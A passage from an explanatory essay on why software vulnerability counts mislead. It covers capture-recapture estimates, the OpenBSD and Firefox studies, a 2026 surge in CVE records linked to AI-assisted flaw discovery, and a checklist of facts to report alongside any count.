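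Products also change between searches. A vendor that fixes the flaws the first team found removes them before the second team arrives, whereas a marked frog goes back into the pond. To avoid this, a company can leave the flaws found by one internal team unfixed until a second team has finished looking, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes. Even then, the result applies only to code that stays the same, and developers who change their code quickly may add flaws faster than they fix them. With a hosted agent, the model may change during the test without the teams knowing.

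The same paper mentions that a company can also plant flaws and check how many its testers find. Finding 8 out of 10 suggests that *d* is about 80%, provided the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. Both methods could work reasonably well for missing permission checks or path traversal in a frozen release. For prompt injection, measuring the success rate of repeated attacks is more useful than estimating the total number of flaws.

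### Following one product for years

The five assumptions are easier to meet when we compare a product with its own past. Rescorla tried this with a May 2003 copy of ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. He followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear sign that testers were running out of flaws. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

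In 2006 Ozment and Schechter answered with better data on a single product, OpenBSD. They merged its security page with four public databases, then searched old versions of the code to find out when each flaw had entered it. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 62% of these were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by the end. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably, so that figure is less precise than it looks.

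Geer describes a second method that gives a rough check. It suits flaws that vendors fix, because it assumes that each search removes the flaws it finds. If two equal searches each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, the total number of flaws is *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found in the first and second searches. For OpenBSD this gives 58² / 30, or about 112, so people had found about 77%. Both estimates imply that a substantial number remained, but both assume constant search effort. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people had looked, for how long, or how skilled they were, so some of the decline in flaws found could reflect fading interest.

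The study's main strength is that the researchers applied the same rules throughout. They grouped closely related flaws found within a few days of each other and counted a bundle of fixes for outside software as one flaw. They acknowledge that this bundling may make OpenBSD look more secure than it was. On the other hand, a plain count doesn't reflect protections that make flaws less harmful without removing them, and OpenBSD's developers had added several.

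In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both became more secure with time, but today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from fixing old code. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years, which gave testers a long time to search it. OpenClaw's developers keep connecting it to new services, each with its own permission checks, so a similar improvement seems unlikely until they slow down.

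### AI-assisted discovery and the surge of 2026

Comparisons over time have become harder because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Epoch AI's dataset shows how quickly reports grew.

| Month in 2026 | CVE records published | Share rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 48% |
| April | 5,649 | 45% |
| July | 9,756 | 56% |
| November | 17,223 | 46% |

The total for January to November was about 106,000, compared with about 48,000 for all of 2025. The non-profit FIRST had forecast 66,000 for the whole year, according to *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) by DefectDojo, a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026) quotes a report that Microsoft's September update alone fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record.

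The share of serious flaws was about the same in November as in January, so an influx of trivial reports doesn't explain the growth. Obscure software makers don't explain it either. Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. In July, these organisations published around 2,500 records of high or critical severity, about five times their highest monthly total before April.

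On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities autonomously, and gave trusted partners access so they could secure their software. Epoch AI links the surge to this model and to later ones from OpenAI. The timing fits, though not perfectly, since the number of records fell slightly from March to April and grew steeply in the following months. We would expect a delay if vendors fix flaws before publishing them. Epoch AI also thinks part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

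Much of the code was probably the same in November as in January, but people were searching it faster. Software is very unlikely to have become four times less secure in that time. Anthropic's two-week search of Firefox, for example, raised the browser's flaw count, but Firefox was presumably safer than before once Mozilla had fixed what the search found.

However, the surge also has a downside. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, already more than the 127 for all of 2025 and a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers who quickly turn high-risk flaws into working attacks. Publishing a flaw may therefore harm people who don't update their software, even though it helps those who do.

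Even the size of the surge depends on who counts. Google's monthly count roughly doubled between January and August, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled, from 4,275 to 12,252. Past totals also change as people score and amend records. When Epoch AI updated its data, the earlier monthly high for the 21 organisations rose from about 440 to about 490.

A rising total for an AI agent therefore needs to be compared with growth across the whole catalogue. If an agent's monthly records doubled between January and July, they grew slightly less than the catalogue did. The overall surge doesn't explain OpenClaw's 470 advisories, which arrived by mid-April, before most of the surge, though automated tools may still have contributed to them. The blog flyingpenguin found 21 accounts credited on the April advisories, up from nine in February. If its theory about a single automated tool is right, the number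 of accounts is a poor guide to how many people were looking for flaws.

### What counts are good for

Counts are still useful as a lower bound on the number of flaws a product had, once we remove duplicates and false reports. If someone has reproduced a flaw and the vendor has fixed it, the flaw was real, regardless of how hard anyone searched. In the example, Product A had at least 40 flaws and Product B at least 20, but these figures are not estimates of the totals. The bound applies to the versions that people tested, since a fully updated product may have none of those flaws left.

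Counts can also reveal a repeated root cause. One advisory about OpenClaw accepting a changeable username could reflect an oversight, but 13 of them point to a fault in the design. That gives the developer a good reason to replace the design instead of patching each case. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether testers searched OpenClaw harder than its rivals.

Flaw counts are also useful for tracking one product over time, if the counting rules stay the same. A vendor could run the same tests on every release and publish all the results, including the bad ones. If it changed its scanner or its definition of a flaw, it could test one release with both the old and new versions, so readers could tell how much of the difference in counts came from the new method rather than the product. Totals also help the people who install patches plan their work, since 80 updates take longer to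 install than 20, whether or not the higher total means the product is less secure.

### What to ask for beside a count

| Fact | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The unit: wordings, flaws, records or products | One fault with five demonstrations can look like five faults |
| Who searched, for how long and with which tools | A famous product looks worse than a neglected one |
| The dates and versions | Readers mistake old flaws for current ones, or a general surge for a decline in one product |
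| What the vendor publishes and what it excludes | Silence looks like security |
| Whether anyone reproduced the findings | False alarms and duplicates enter the total |
| The severity, and the settings an attack needs | A false line in a log counts as much as a stolen mailbox |
| How many flaws have fixes, and how many users have installed them | Nobody can tell how many people are still at risk |
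| Any known attacks | Readers confuse a proof of concept with harm |

The study of OpenClaw's 470 advisories gives several of these facts, including the unit, the dates and the severity. Like most counts in the six cases, it doesn't report the effort behind the findings. Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a new flaw might be a better measure of security than the rate of reports, but in 2006 such costs were hard to observe. AI-assisted testing could make them easier to estimate, because a company can record how much computing time its automated tester used. If vendors published the computing time with each count, readers could see whether new flaws in a product were becoming harder to find.
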